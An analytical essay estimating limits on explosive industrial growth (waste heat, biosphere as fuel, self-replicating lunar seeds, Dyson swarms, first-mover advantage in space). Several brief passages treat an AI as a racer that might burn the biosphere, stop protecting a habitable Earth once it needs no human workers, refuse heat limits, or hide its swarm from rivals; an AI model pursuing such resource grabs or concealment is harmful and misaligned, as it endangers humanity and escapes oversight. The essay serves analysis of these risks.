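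The Sahara has few inhabitants, but states own it. A racer looking for places that nobody owns would find them mostly at sea. Davidson mentions the high seas as an unclaimed resource that a country could seize. They cover a little under half the planet, although a United Nations treaty puts the minerals beneath them under an international authority. Covering all of them with floating solar panels could in principle allow nearly nine doublings, but it would darken the ocean and kill much of what lives in it.

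A racer could grow for quite a while in unowned deserts and oceans without taking land from people. But these places have no ports, machine shops or electricity, and the racer would have to build them with industry it already had elsewhere. Deserts and oceans can therefore substitute for human-held land, but not for the human-held factories a racer may need at the start.

### The biosphere as fuel

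Soares, who argues that an AI could harvest the biosphere as well as the Sun, regards living things as useful fuel. It is easy to check how much fuel there is. All life on Earth contains roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, about four fifths of it in plants and most of the rest in bacteria. Burning plant matter releases about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon in it, and applying that figure to everything alive gives:

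5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 3.8 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 2.1 × 10²² J

Sunlight brings 1.5 × 10²² joules to Earth each day, and the whole biosphere holds about a day and a half's worth of that energy. The same amount would cover 35 years of human energy use at the current rate, so whether it counts as a lot depends on how much energy a racer uses. After six doublings from today's level, industry would use that much in about half a year, and after ten doublings in 12 days.

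A small racer could live off the biosphere's energy for centuries, but it would be short of power stations rather than fuel. Proven reserves of coal, oil and gas hold roughly twice as much energy as all living things, in a more concentrated form, and humans have already built the equipment to extract and burn them. Once a racer had enough machinery to use every forest, it would exhaust them fairly quickly.

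Solar panels would usually be a better use of forested land than burning the trees for energy, though the forest would be lost either way. A dense tropical forest holds about 15 kilograms of carbon per square metre and would release 570 megajoules per square metre if burned. Solar panels delivering 37 watts per square metre produce that much electricity in six months and continue producing after that.

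Soares's claim is strongest for machines small enough to feed on plants directly. They could use living matter as both fuel and building material, and it already covers most of the land, so they would not need mines or power lines. If their number doubled every few days, a supply that lasted only months would be enough. But the claim then depends on the same unproven technology as Yudkowsky's scenario. The biosphere is a poor fuel for more conventional robots and factories.

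A habitable Earth also helps a racer by keeping the workers alive. In the first stage of the industrial explosion, that would be reason enough to protect farmland and a stable climate. That reason weakens as robots take over the work, unless the racer cares about people for their own sake.

### How much growth can Earth take?

Today's energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal all the sunlight reaching Earth. People would be in trouble long before then, because nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat.

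At present, waste heat hardly matters. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts for the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that humans have added. Clean energy could in principle stop greenhouse warming, but it can't stop waste heat, because a nuclear or fusion plant produces it just as a coal plant does.

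To work out the effect, Balbi and Lingam balance the heat that Earth takes in against the heat it radiates into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + f)^¼ − 1]

Here T₀ is the present average temperature, about 288 kelvin (15 °C), ΔT is the warming, and f is waste heat divided by the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Earth reflects about 30 percent of incoming sunlight and absorbs the rest, 1.22 × 10¹⁷ watts. One percent of that is 64 times current human energy use, or six doublings.

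| Doublings from today | Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming if none of the energy is solar | Share of Earth's land needed if all of it is solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016% | 0.01 °C | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.1 °C | 3% |
| 6 | 1% | 0.7 °C | 22% |
| 8 | 4% | 2.8 °C | 88% |
| 10 | 16% | 11 °C | more than all of it |
| 13 | 128% | 66 °C | more than all of it |

At six doublings, waste heat adds 2.4 watts per square metre on top of the heating from those greenhouse gases, which is almost as much as they add now. Two more doublings bring nearly 3 °C of warming, along with heatwaves, crop failures and rising seas. At ten doublings, large parts of the planet would become too hot for people to survive outdoors, and at 13 the average temperature would be about 80 °C.

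The formula is very simple and probably underestimates the warming. Balbi and Lingam compared it with detailed climate simulations of waste heat over the United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula also gives the temperature at which Earth would eventually settle, but oceans warm slowly, so a racer that doubled every year could double several more times before people felt the full effect of the heat it had already released.

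Solar power adds less heat, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. As Balbi and Lingam explain, panels add heat to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. If panels reflect 10 percent of the light, replace surroundings that reflect 30 percent, and convert 20 percent into electricity, they add about one watt of heat per watt of electricity. A typical nuclear plant releases about three. Over dark ocean, panels would add almost no heat. But a racer who chose solar power to limit heating would soon need an enormous area, as the last column of the table shows. Six doublings would take more than a fifth of all land, and eight would take nearly all of it, unless many of the panels were placed at sea.

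More efficient machines wouldn't gain much time either. If racers cut their waste heat to a tenth, they would gain just over three doublings. Balbi and Lingam find that an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within about a thousand years if energy use grows one percent a year. If industry doubled every year, the same growth would take little more than a decade.

This makes the very short doubling times in *The industrial explosion* harder to reach on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to halve after every one to five doublings, and they calculate that it could fall to days or even hours before the planet is full. They start from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and allow growth to 100 trillion, running on five percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, which leaves plenty of room for growth to speed up. But power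 stations and mines are already a large industry, which could double only nine times before it used five percent of that sunlight. Getting that much power from nuclear plants would eventually warm the planet by nearly 6 °C, and getting it from today's solar panels would require covering about half of Earth's surface. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold growth back.

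Even so, the time available is short. Suppose all of industry starts with a doubling time of one year, and that this time halves after every three doublings. Industry then doubles six times in about four and a half years. The next three doublings, which raise the eventual warming from 0.7 °C to more than 5 °C, take nine months.

Even if a racer paid for every mine and power station it used, its heat would still ruin the harvests of people who had sold it nothing. Each racer gets the full benefit of its own growth but bears only part of the harm from warming, so one that held back at six doublings would risk falling behind a rival and living with the rival's heat anyway. Governments and companies have citizens and customers who can't survive at ten doublings, so they have a strong reason to agree on a limit. Machines can work in places far too hot for people, so an AI system that no longer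 needed human workers would have much less reason to agree to one.

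## How much sooner does a larger base on Earth get industry going in space?

Industry on Earth can double perhaps eight more times before its heat seriously harms people, while using the Sun's whole output would take 44 doublings from today. Most of a long race would have to happen in space. No racer could launch that much industry from the ground, so each would send a small factory, called a seed, to build the rest from local rock and sunlight. A larger base on Earth helps mainly by letting a racer send a bigger seed or get it there earlier.

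### How a seed would grow

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would use local materials to expand until it could copy itself. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) puts its copying time at one year.

A cheaper plan comes from Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. It starts with machines that can't copy themselves and improves them until they can:

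1. Rockets land a first set of machines weighing 7.7 tonnes. It includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots.
2. The excavators dig up lunar soil and polar ice, and the plants turn these into metals, ceramics, gases and eventually plastics.
3. The solar-cell machine adds more power than the next set will need. The first set runs on 64 kilowatts.
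4. The printers make about four kilograms of parts an hour, and the robots assemble them into a second set. People on Earth steer the robots at first.

Machines in the second generation weigh 2.5 times as much as those in the first because their alloys are so poor, and their electronics still come from Earth. Later generations improve, and the fifth makes its own computer chips. In the fast version of the plan, rockets land a total of 41 tonnes on the Moon, which ends up with about 40,000 tonnes of industry.

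Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and the results depend heavily on how fast the printers work. If the printers run at the planned speed and power is available 70 percent of the time, the first set of machines makes about 25 tonnes of parts a year, roughly three times its own weight. The metal and plastic printers on sale when the assessment was written managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour each. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) retests the same set of machines and adds the possibility that a fifth of the output fails inspection. With that loss, the set would make just over two tonnes a year if each printer made 0.1 kilograms an hour and power was available 40 percent of the time. At that rate, it would need more than three years to produce its own weight, and considerably longer to build the heavier second set.

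Metal can also be shaped by ordinary industrial machines instead of being printed. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, points out that these machines process their own weight in a few days. Even if each piece of metal has to pass through about five machines, together they can process their combined weight in 12 to 20 days. A doubling time of around a year therefore looks possible if robots can do the assembly and repairs. Nobody has built a factory that does all of this, on the Moon or on Earth.

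### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, modelled the other end of the process, in which a racer turns the planet Mercury into a Dyson swarm. Mercury is close to the Sun, rich in metal and small enough to have fairly weak gravity. The model makes these assumptions:

- The racer starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as useful power.
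- A tenth of that power throws material into space, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

New collectors send back more power, which lifts more material to make more collectors, and this feedback is very strong. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,100 watts per square metre, so the first panels supply 3 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes into lifting. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the panels can lift roughly a million tonnes a year. The collectors weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, so half of that material is enough to make about 136 square kilometres of collectors.

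One square kilometre therefore supplies enough energy in a year to make more than a hundred others, though the racer must wait five years to use them. On these assumptions, the swarm would produce more power than humanity uses today after about 11 years. Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, and the last collectors would reach their orbits up to five years later. By then the swarm would have doubled 55 times from the original panels, or once every eight months on average.

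Most of the planet's mass leaves in the last four years, because four years at that pace is enough time for six doublings. For the first two decades, the planet would look almost untouched.

The length of the project depends mostly on the five-year wait. If the racer could process and place the material in one year instead, the same arithmetic would give a total of about ten years. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation could spread between galaxies fairly easily, which makes it more puzzling that we see no aliens. They weren't forecasting when anyone would do this.

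### Beamed power and melting machines

The best-known objections concern the power that has to reach Mercury near the end, around 10²⁴ watts. Mirrors can't deliver that much, because no arrangement of them can make a surface brighter than the Sun's own. This limits a planet of Mercury's size to about 5 × 10²¹ watts of focused sunlight. One critic argued that the model therefore breaks the laws of thermodynamics.

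Sandberg replied that the model's collectors convert sunlight into electricity for this step and send it to Mercury as microwaves or something similar, rather than using mirrors. The conversions waste energy, but not enough to change the result by orders of magnitude. This seems right, since solar-powered lasers can already heat a target to temperatures above the Sun's. Thermodynamics allows this because the solar panels give off plenty of waste heat elsewhere.

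Heat at the receiving end is a much more serious problem. The blogger thequantummilkman calculates in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that if the Sun's whole output went into Mercury as heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. In the model, Mercury never receives that much power, because the collectors made from material lifted in the last five years aren't working yet when the planet is used up. But even 10²⁴ watts would heat the surface to roughly 20,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000.

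At 2,000 kelvin, around the melting point of Mercury's rocks, the planet can radiate 6.7 × 10¹⁹ watts. If every watt used to lift material produces one watt of heat, taking the planet apart at that temperature would take about 850 years. It would take 53 years at 4,000 kelvin and nearly 14,000 years at 1,000 kelvin. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 31 years can't be right for the design they describe unless someone finds a way around this heat limit.

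A racer could easily avoid most of it by using less of the planet. Their collectors weigh as much as iron sheets half a millimetre thick. Collectors a hundred times lighter would need only a hundredth of the material, which would take about 14 years to lift at 2,000 kelvin. Sandberg now prefers very light foil collectors, which he says could be made from the biggest asteroids alone, leaving Mercury intact.

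Asteroids also have the advantages of weak gravity and of being spread out, which lets them get rid of heat more easily than one planet. But the whole asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, and sunlight there is about fifty times weaker than at Mercury. Spread around the Sun at Mercury's distance, the belt would come to only 57 grams per square metre, so this plan works only with lightweight collectors. Sandberg's main worry is how a racer would decide how many machines of each kind to build at each moment.

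For a race that starts on Earth, the heat problem comes very late. A racer would reach the 2,000-kelvin limit after about two decades, when it controlled more than three million times as much energy as humanity uses today. Heat could therefore postpone a complete swarm by centuries without much delaying when space industry outgrows anything on Earth.

### What a larger seed saves

In the Mercury model, starting with ten square kilometres of panels instead of one would finish the project about 26 months sooner. Starting with ten percent more panels would save about a month.

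The same calculation works for any seed that grows exponentially. If a seed of size S has to reach a final size F, and its doubling time is T, this takes

time = T × log₂(F/S)

Suppose a racer lands a 1,000-tonne seed and wants to grow it into a swarm of 10¹⁷ tonnes, about a tenth of the mass of the largest asteroid, Ceres. That is enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with a foil of 2.4 grams per square metre. Growing the seed by 14 orders of magnitude takes about 46.5 doublings. A seed ten times as large needs 3.3 fewer doublings, and a seed ten percent larger needs 0.14 fewer.

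| Doubling time | Whole project | Saved by a tenfold larger seed | Saved by a 10% larger seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 233 years | 17 years | 8 months |
| One year | 47 years | 3.3 years | 50 days |
| One month | 3.9 years | 3.3 months | 4 days |

A seed ten times larger shortens the project by only seven percent. If a racer seized enough factories on Earth to launch a seed ten percent larger, it would shorten the time needed to finish the swarm by only 0.3 percent.

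Later shipments matter even less. Suppose the racer lands another 1,000 tonnes after every doubling time, forever. The shipment that arrives one doubling late is worth half as much as the original seed, the next is worth a quarter, and so on, so all the later shipments together add only as much as the first one did. As long as the colony can make everything it needs, Earth's contribution is worth most at the beginning and soon becomes negligible.

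But a racer with rivals also cares about who arrives first. If two racers start on the same day with the same technology, the one with the larger seed reaches every stage of growth before the other. Fifty days in a 47-year project could matter a great deal if whoever reaches a place first can keep it, even though it hardly matters to someone who is only waiting for the swarm. Metzger and colleagues thought the first nation to start such an industry would have "a perpetual lead" over any nation that followed.

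It is less clear how often seed size would decide the order, because small differences in growth rate matter more than small differences in seed size. Over 46.5 doublings, a racer with a ten percent larger seed loses to a rival whose industry doubles every 363 days instead of every 365. Even a racer with a tenfold larger seed loses to a rival with an eight percent shorter doubling time. One failed landing could delay either racer by more than 50 days. Human holdings are therefore most likely to decide the order when racers have nearly identical machines, perhaps because they have copied each other, or when one racer has vastly more industry than the other.

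### Why there may be a smallest workable seed

The logarithm applies only if a small seed works like a scaled-down version of a larger one. Real factories don't scale down this way, since half a chip plant makes no chips. If a seed has to weigh 100 tonnes before it can grow at all, a racer that can land only 50 tonnes has to wait, expand on Earth, or find a better design, rather than simply finishing one doubling later.

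Nobody knows how small a seed could be. Armstrong and Sandberg use a 30-gram replicator for their intergalactic probes, based on what acorns can do. They take their upper limit of 500 tonnes from a conservative 1980 design. If 30 grams is enough, almost anyone with a rocket could start. With methods closer to existing industry, the minimum size depends mostly on closure, or how much of itself the factory can make without supplies from Earth.

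*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) notes that the earlier 100-tonne factory had a closure of only 80 percent, so the other 20 percent of each new factory would come from Earth. Importing that much is easy at first, but after ten doublings Earth would have had to supply more than 20,000 tonnes. A seed that could make everything would have to be heavier.

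Chips are the hardest part. Metzger and colleagues explain that the machines that make them are too heavy and complicated for a small seed to include. But if the colony never learns to make its own chips, its imports grow exponentially along with everything else and become too expensive within a few decades. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* adds that a surplus of one product can't make up for a shortage of another. A colony with plenty of spare steel still stops growing if it runs out of motors, solar cells or electronics.

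Metzger's plan has the first set of machines making solar cells on the Moon, but Shubov suspects that depositing the thin layers of semiconductor may be too difficult for a lunar base. He would bring the cells from Earth and cover them with lunar glass. Some lightweight cells produce about a kilowatt per kilogram, so 100 tonnes of them would supply around 100 megawatts. That is a lot of power for a small colony but very little for a large one.

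Rare materials seem easier to deal with, at least for a racer that can reach several places. The Moon has little carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen outside its polar ice. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) finds that adding asteroid material would allow a lunar factory to close its cycle completely. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, suggests that Mars is one of the few bodies that might have all the necessary materials on its own, and expects dependence on Earth for precision parts to decline in stages.

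While that dependence lasts, industry on Earth matters much more than the logarithm suggests. Electronics make up about five percent of the mass of Metzger's first set. If a lunar colony has to import all its electronics and its owner can land 5,400 tonnes of them a year, the colony can add at most 108,000 tonnes a year. A colony that began with 100 tonnes and doubled every year would reach this limit after about ten years, then grow by the same amount each year. A rival with twice the supply of electronics and launches could add twice as much each year for as long as both colonies needed imports. The first colony to make its own electronics could go back to doubling.

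Metzger's two main scenarios show a similar effect. In the slow one, rockets land 12 tonnes, and the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of industry. In the fast one, they land 41 tonnes, and it ends up with about 40,000. By the logarithm, landing 3.4 times the mass should add less than two doublings, but the fast scenario ends up eight doublings ahead. Part of the difference arises because the slow scenario also runs its machines at half speed. But the fast scenario could run them at full speed only because Earth kept sending the electronics that faster growth required.

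Some human holdings are therefore much more valuable than others. Ten percent more of everything would hardly change when a racer gets industry going in space, but access to working chip plants and their suppliers could determine whether it can start at all, and how fast it grows until its colony no longer needs them.

### Rockets and orbital data centres in late 2026

Getting 100 tonnes to the Moon is no longer an absurd amount of transport. Metzger and colleagues estimate that every kilogram landed near the lunar poles requires about four kilograms in low Earth orbit. SpaceX's Starship, a rocket that should carry about 150 tonnes to orbit when fully reusable, could in principle launch that much in three flights. At the present price of roughly $1,500 per kilogram to orbit, the launches would cost about $600 million, which is small change next to what technology companies spend on data centres.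 (The cost of developing the factory would come on top of this.)

Starship is still at an early stage. It has reached orbit only twice, according to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026). In mid-November 2026 SpaceX caught the upper stage after an orbital flight for the first time (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*). Reusing that stage would make launches cheap. American regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. If each carried 150 tonnes, they could land some 5,400 tonnes a year on the Moon, more than fifty times the mass of NASA's seed.

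The companies paying for these rockets want to use them to launch data centres. In November the US communications regulator licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites under the name Starmind. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that they would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at 500 to about 1,000 kilometres. Jewett (2026), in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, reports that Google has booked a flight on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket for its own project.

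SpaceX has a licence for a million satellites but is far from having that many in orbit. It says its goal requires thousands of launches a year, and the first deadline in the licence isn't until 2033. Canales, who used to work for a company that petitioned the regulator over the plan, expects a pilot fleet at most.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) is more optimistic. It estimates that orbital data centres could match the cost of those on the ground if launches fell to about $100 per kilogram, which would require using each Starship about ten times. Solar panels in a suitable orbit produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on Earth. Cooling looks manageable, but nobody could replace broken chips. Leaving aside the effects of transformative AI, Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030,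 but thinks much of the computing capacity that companies add during the 2030s could go there. The consultancy BCG estimates that an orbital data centre currently costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on the ground, and doubts that orbit will become competitive.

Whatever these satellites cost, they would move some of a racer's energy supply into space long before its factories. In Forethought's middle scenario, a gigawatt of orbital computing costs $35 billion over five years, of which $25.6 billion is computer hardware. That hardware will still depend on chips made in factories on Earth, even though Nvidia has worked with SpaceX to redesign one of its AI computing platforms for space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

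## Can an early lead become lasting control of the solar system?

Once a colony in space can make its own chips, its owner no longer needs Earth to keep growing. The owner's share of the solar system then depends on how much its rivals can claim. Davidson's second argument in the Forethought essay about outgrowing the rest of the world, which he calls the Grabbing New Resources Argument, is that a country could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military strength to take resources that nobody owns yet, above all the Sun's energy. If it took nearly all of them, it would control more than 99.9 percent of the solar system's resources.

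A country with 60 percent of world output might claim only 60 percent of the resources in space. Its lead would then become permanent, because the others would have no unclaimed resources left to catch up with, but it wouldn't grow. Davidson thinks other countries might insist on their share, since they could see that the leader would otherwise dominate them. The leader might still get more than its share by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, or because of some winner-takes-all mechanism in space. He doesn't try to settle which of these outcomes is most likely.

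Such a mechanism would have to be strong. To go from 60 to 90 percent, the leader must turn an advantage of 1.5 to 1 into one of 9 to 1. Economists often model contests by assuming that each side's share of the prize is proportional to some power of its strength. If shares were proportional to the square of each racer's size, a leader with 60 percent would get 69 percent. Reaching 90 percent would require an exponent above five.

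A head start works much better. Suppose the leader sends a seed 1.5 times as large as everyone else's combined, and all seeds grow at the same rate. Starting growth 2.6 doublings earlier gives the leader the whole factor of six. That head start is about two years and seven months at one doubling a year, or 11 weeks at one doubling a month.

### What counts as a claim

Whether an early lead lasts depends largely on what a racer has to do to claim something. If it has to build there, most claims come very late, because the last ten doublings account for 99.9 percent of all the building. A temporary lead then becomes permanent only if it lasts until most of the building happens. For example, if a racer has 90 percent of all space industry until ten doublings remain, and its rivals then copy its machines and get half of all further growth, the racer finishes with 50.04 percent.

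An early lead would be worth far more if arriving first were enough to secure control. The four largest asteroids contain about 60 percent of the asteroid belt's mass, so a racer could claim most of that mass with four small landers if everyone else respected the claim. But rivals would have little reason to respect a claim made by landers that could neither defend the asteroids nor destroy them, as the owners in Sandberg's model can destroy what they own.

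Smaller and scarcer places are easier to occupy. The Belfer Center's *New Space Race* describes the Moon's south pole, which probably has a lot of water ice, as a focus of competition between the United States and China. It says that reaching such places first can bring influence over later access to resources and their use. A racer that held the best ice deposits could slow rivals that relied on lunar ice, though some asteroids also contain water.

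### Five times the energy

Jordan Stone, a visiting scholar at Forethought who works on space governance, has made the most detailed case that a small lead in space could be decisive. He thinks one racer could take control of humanity's long-term future at three stages: on Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines; in the solar system, by building a Dyson swarm; and in the galaxy. He guesses that the stage on Earth determines about 70 percent of who controls that future, and the swarm almost all of the rest. He thinks construction of the swarm could start between 2035 and 2060.

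Stone compares two racers building swarms and finds that the one that starts slightly earlier has about five times as much energy after about 36 years, the time it takes to build a full swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury model. The swarm in that model doubles about every eight months, so a fivefold lead corresponds to a head start of about 19 months.

Stone describes the imbalance as appearing near the end, when the feedback between collectors and mining takes hold. This is misleading, because steady exponential growth keeps the ratio at about five to one throughout. If the racers divided all the available sunlight in that ratio, the leader would have 83 percent, but the rival would still have an enormous amount of energy. Stone suggests that the leader could use its advantage to destroy the rival, but says it is unclear exactly how.

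In one of Stone's scenarios, the head start is longer. An asteroid-mining company begins five years before anyone else because it already has claims and equipment in space. At one doubling every eight months, its lead would be nearly 200 to 1, and it would end up with more than 99 percent.

Stone also estimates that the first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years and about 150 times after five. So if the first mover spent $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

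The multiplication is right, but the growth figures don't fit steady compounding. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling every 7.6 months, which would give about 240 times the original area after five years instead of 150. They don't fit the original Mercury model either, because its five-year wait for new collectors means that the swarm wouldn't have grown at all after four. (Stone considers that wait far too long for the robots he has in mind.)

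The $40 billion is not prohibitive, since the largest technology companies spent ten times as much on capital projects in 2025. Launch capacity would probably be harder to find than the money. At today's launch price, $40 billion would buy the rival about 27,000 tonnes in low Earth orbit, but launching it all would take 15 months at the rate American regulators have approved for Starship. By then the leader's swarm would have grown almost fourfold again.

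A rival that wanted to catch up by size alone would need many more factories and launch sites on Earth than the leader had used. This would work for only a few years. If the leader kept doubling every 7.6 months, matching it after ten years would cost about $29 trillion, roughly what the United States economy produces in a year. From then on, the rival's only realistic hope would be machines that copied themselves faster than the leader's.

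Stone's most dramatic number concerns a partly built swarm. He writes that 0.1 percent of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. This is wrong on any reading of "Earth". A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts:

- It is 20 billion times human energy use.
- It is 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.
- If collectors deliver only a third of it as useful power, as in the Mercury model, it is 6.7 billion times human energy use. Stone may simply have lost a zero.

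He adds that a racer with 0.1 percent of a swarm is at least 80 percent of the way to a full one, measured in time. That is about right. Growing the last thousandfold takes ten doublings, and the Mercury model needs 55 in total, so the racer would be 82 percent of the way there. A racer that started from a 1,000-tonne seed and aimed for a lightweight swarm would be 79 percent of the way.

The error doesn't weaken Stone's argument much, since any of these multiples would far exceed industry on Earth. But the timing counts against the argument, because for about the first 11 years of the Mercury model, a rival that controlled most of Earth's industry would be stronger than the swarm's owner and could respond.

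### Would rivals fall behind in the first place?

Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Stone's argument, doubted that a large gap would open. He wrote that anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably also build it on Earth, so every faction with the technology would be expanding as fast as it could. He agreed that a one-year gap would be decisive, and said that this is why no faction with the technology would allow one. He compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

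This is a good reason to think no capable racer would choose to sit out the start. It applies less to racers that want to start but can't, because they are still copying the machines or waiting for chips. If industry doubles every month, an involuntary 11-week delay is enough to raise the leader's share from 60 percent to 90 percent.

Stone replied that a racer trailing on Earth could start a swarm while the leader was still concentrating on Earth. The trailing racer might already have mines in space, make an investment that other countries considered absurd, or face rivals too busy surviving to spend anything on space. This seems possible, but the resulting lead also seems easy to lose. A seed would take only a small share of a leading country's industrial resources, so once the leader noticed, it could launch a larger one.

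Davidson questioned whether space would matter at all. He couldn't tell whether Stone's first-mover advantage came from anything specific to space or just from superexponential growth. He guessed that Earth has room for so many orders of magnitude of growth that one racer could gain a decisive advantage without leaving the planet. Stone answered that growth on Earth eventually reaches a limit, so an earlier start in space might still help, and that rivals might shut each other out of space.

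The growth law shows what Davidson's guess requires. In a simple case, a leader starts with 60 percent of the world's industry, a single rival bloc has the other 40, and neither trades with or copies the other. With p = 2, the leader reaches 90 percent after total industry has doubled between three and four times, well within the eight or so doublings Earth can take before heat seriously harms people. But if the leader's industry doubles in a year at the start, it has to be doubling in about three weeks by then. With p = 1.2, total industry has to double 13 times before the leader reaches 90 percent, far more than Earth can take.

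So Davidson is right if growth accelerates strongly and keeps accelerating until factories copy themselves in weeks. If growth accelerates only mildly, the race would still be undecided when the competitors leave Earth.

### Building closer to the Sun

A racer could also try to take sunlight that its rivals already use. Stone points out that nothing prevents it from placing collectors between the Sun and a rival's swarm. He expects this to start a race towards closer orbits, which ends where collectors melt or become too hard to cool. He thinks this makes it less likely that several owners could share the Sun peacefully.

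For most of the race, however, shading has little effect. Collectors that cover 0.1 percent of the sky around the Sun block 0.1 percent of its light. Shading could cripple a rival only in the last few doublings.

By then it might help a latecomer more than the leader. The area needed to surround the Sun shrinks with the square of the distance, while a collector's temperature rises only with the inverse square root. A flat black sheet facing the Sun at Mercury's distance settles at about 530 kelvin. A sheet that could work at twice that temperature could orbit at a quarter of the distance, where a complete swarm needs only a sixteenth of the area. A rival with such heat-resistant collectors could take all the light from a swarm 16 times as large by orbiting inside it. Ordinary solar cells fail long before 1,060 kelvin, so the rival would need some other way of using the light. The advantage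 belongs to whoever has the best design, as Stone himself says, and that needn't be whoever started first.

Crowding is a better candidate for a true first-mover advantage. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), which discusses work by the astronomer Brian Lacki, notes that only a limited number of collector belts fit into a swarm without crossing. Early arrivals could fill the orbits that don't cross, and latecomers would have to risk collisions. Still, the racer with more collectors would have more to lose from a collision, which gives even a small latecomer some bargaining power.

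### Hiding a swarm

Stone suggests that a racer could keep rivals from responding by disguising the beginning of a swarm as asteroid mining. The collectors would be so thin that telescopes on Earth couldn't see them edge-on, and if the asteroid were on the far side of the Sun, the Sun's glare would hide the work there. Even if someone noticed the collectors, the owner could say they were only there to power the mine. Stone gives this about a 20 percent chance of working, and even then only for a short time.

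Hiding the swarm wouldn't have to work for long. With a doubling time of eight months, a leader that started with 60 percent and hid its swarm for 20 months would get its sixfold gain.

But it is hard to keep collectors edge-on to Earth, because they have to face the Sun to work at full power. A collector facing the Sun from inside Earth's orbit is edge-on to Earth at only two points each time it laps the planet. One that orbits farther out than Earth, as most asteroids do, is never edge-on. The owner could tilt the collectors away from the Sun to hide them, but they would then collect less energy and the swarm would grow more slowly. Hiding behind the Sun works only if no rival has a telescope anywhere else in the solar system, which is unlikely when all the rivals are trying to expand into space.

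The preparations would be even harder to hide, because developing self-replicating space industry would take a great many engineers, test flights and chip orders. Once a racer had a mine, it could probably keep the mine's purpose secret for a while.

### Blocking launches

The most direct way to keep rivals out of space is to stop them from leaving Earth. One proposed method is to leave first and then fill the orbits around Earth with debris. Fin Moorhouse concluded that this probably wouldn't work in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note he describes as rough.

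The main reason is that a rocket leaving Earth crosses the crowded region in minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. Moorhouse estimates that at present debris would destroy about one departing rocket in two million. He thinks Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which collisions create debris that causes more collisions, could well happen by accident if launches increased greatly and nobody got better at cleaning up. Even then, nearly four out of five rockets would get through in a scenario he considers close to the worst case.

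Moorhouse is somewhat more worried about deliberate pollution, which could be worse. But rockets could carry shielding, which they mostly lack today because collisions are so rare. An attacker would also struggle to do enough damage quickly or in secret, so Moorhouse thinks countries could fairly easily monitor an agreement against such pollution. He considers it more plausible that somebody would make the most useful orbits unusable for satellites, or threaten to. That would hurt a racer that kept its data centres there, but it wouldn't trap anyone on Earth.

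His finding applies only to blocking launches with debris. Forethought's summary, *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, says that other, much better techniques might exist, and that armed forces very likely already think about the related problem of stopping missiles soon after launch.

A racer with enough power on Earth might need no special technique to keep rivals out of space, because it could simply refuse them permission to launch. Rockets leave from a small number of known sites, and they need factories, fuel and a government that allows them to fly. Of the proposed mechanisms, controlling these depends most on holdings on Earth. It could turn a 60 percent share into nearly everything, because a rival that never launches a seed gets nothing. It would not work against a rival whose colony can already grow by itself.

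### What the law allows

The main law on claims in space, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, bars countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. All countries may explore and use space freely and must have free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Governments are responsible for what their companies do in space and must authorise and supervise those activities.

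The treaty doesn't specify who owns extracted material. Under a 2015 United States law, American citizens who commercially recover resources from an asteroid or elsewhere in space may own, use and sell them, subject to the country's international obligations. The law also states that it does not assert United States sovereignty over any celestial body. According to Global Security Review, the United States and Luxembourg were among the first countries to treat space resources as property, while Russia objects, citing the treaty's description of space as the "province of all mankind".

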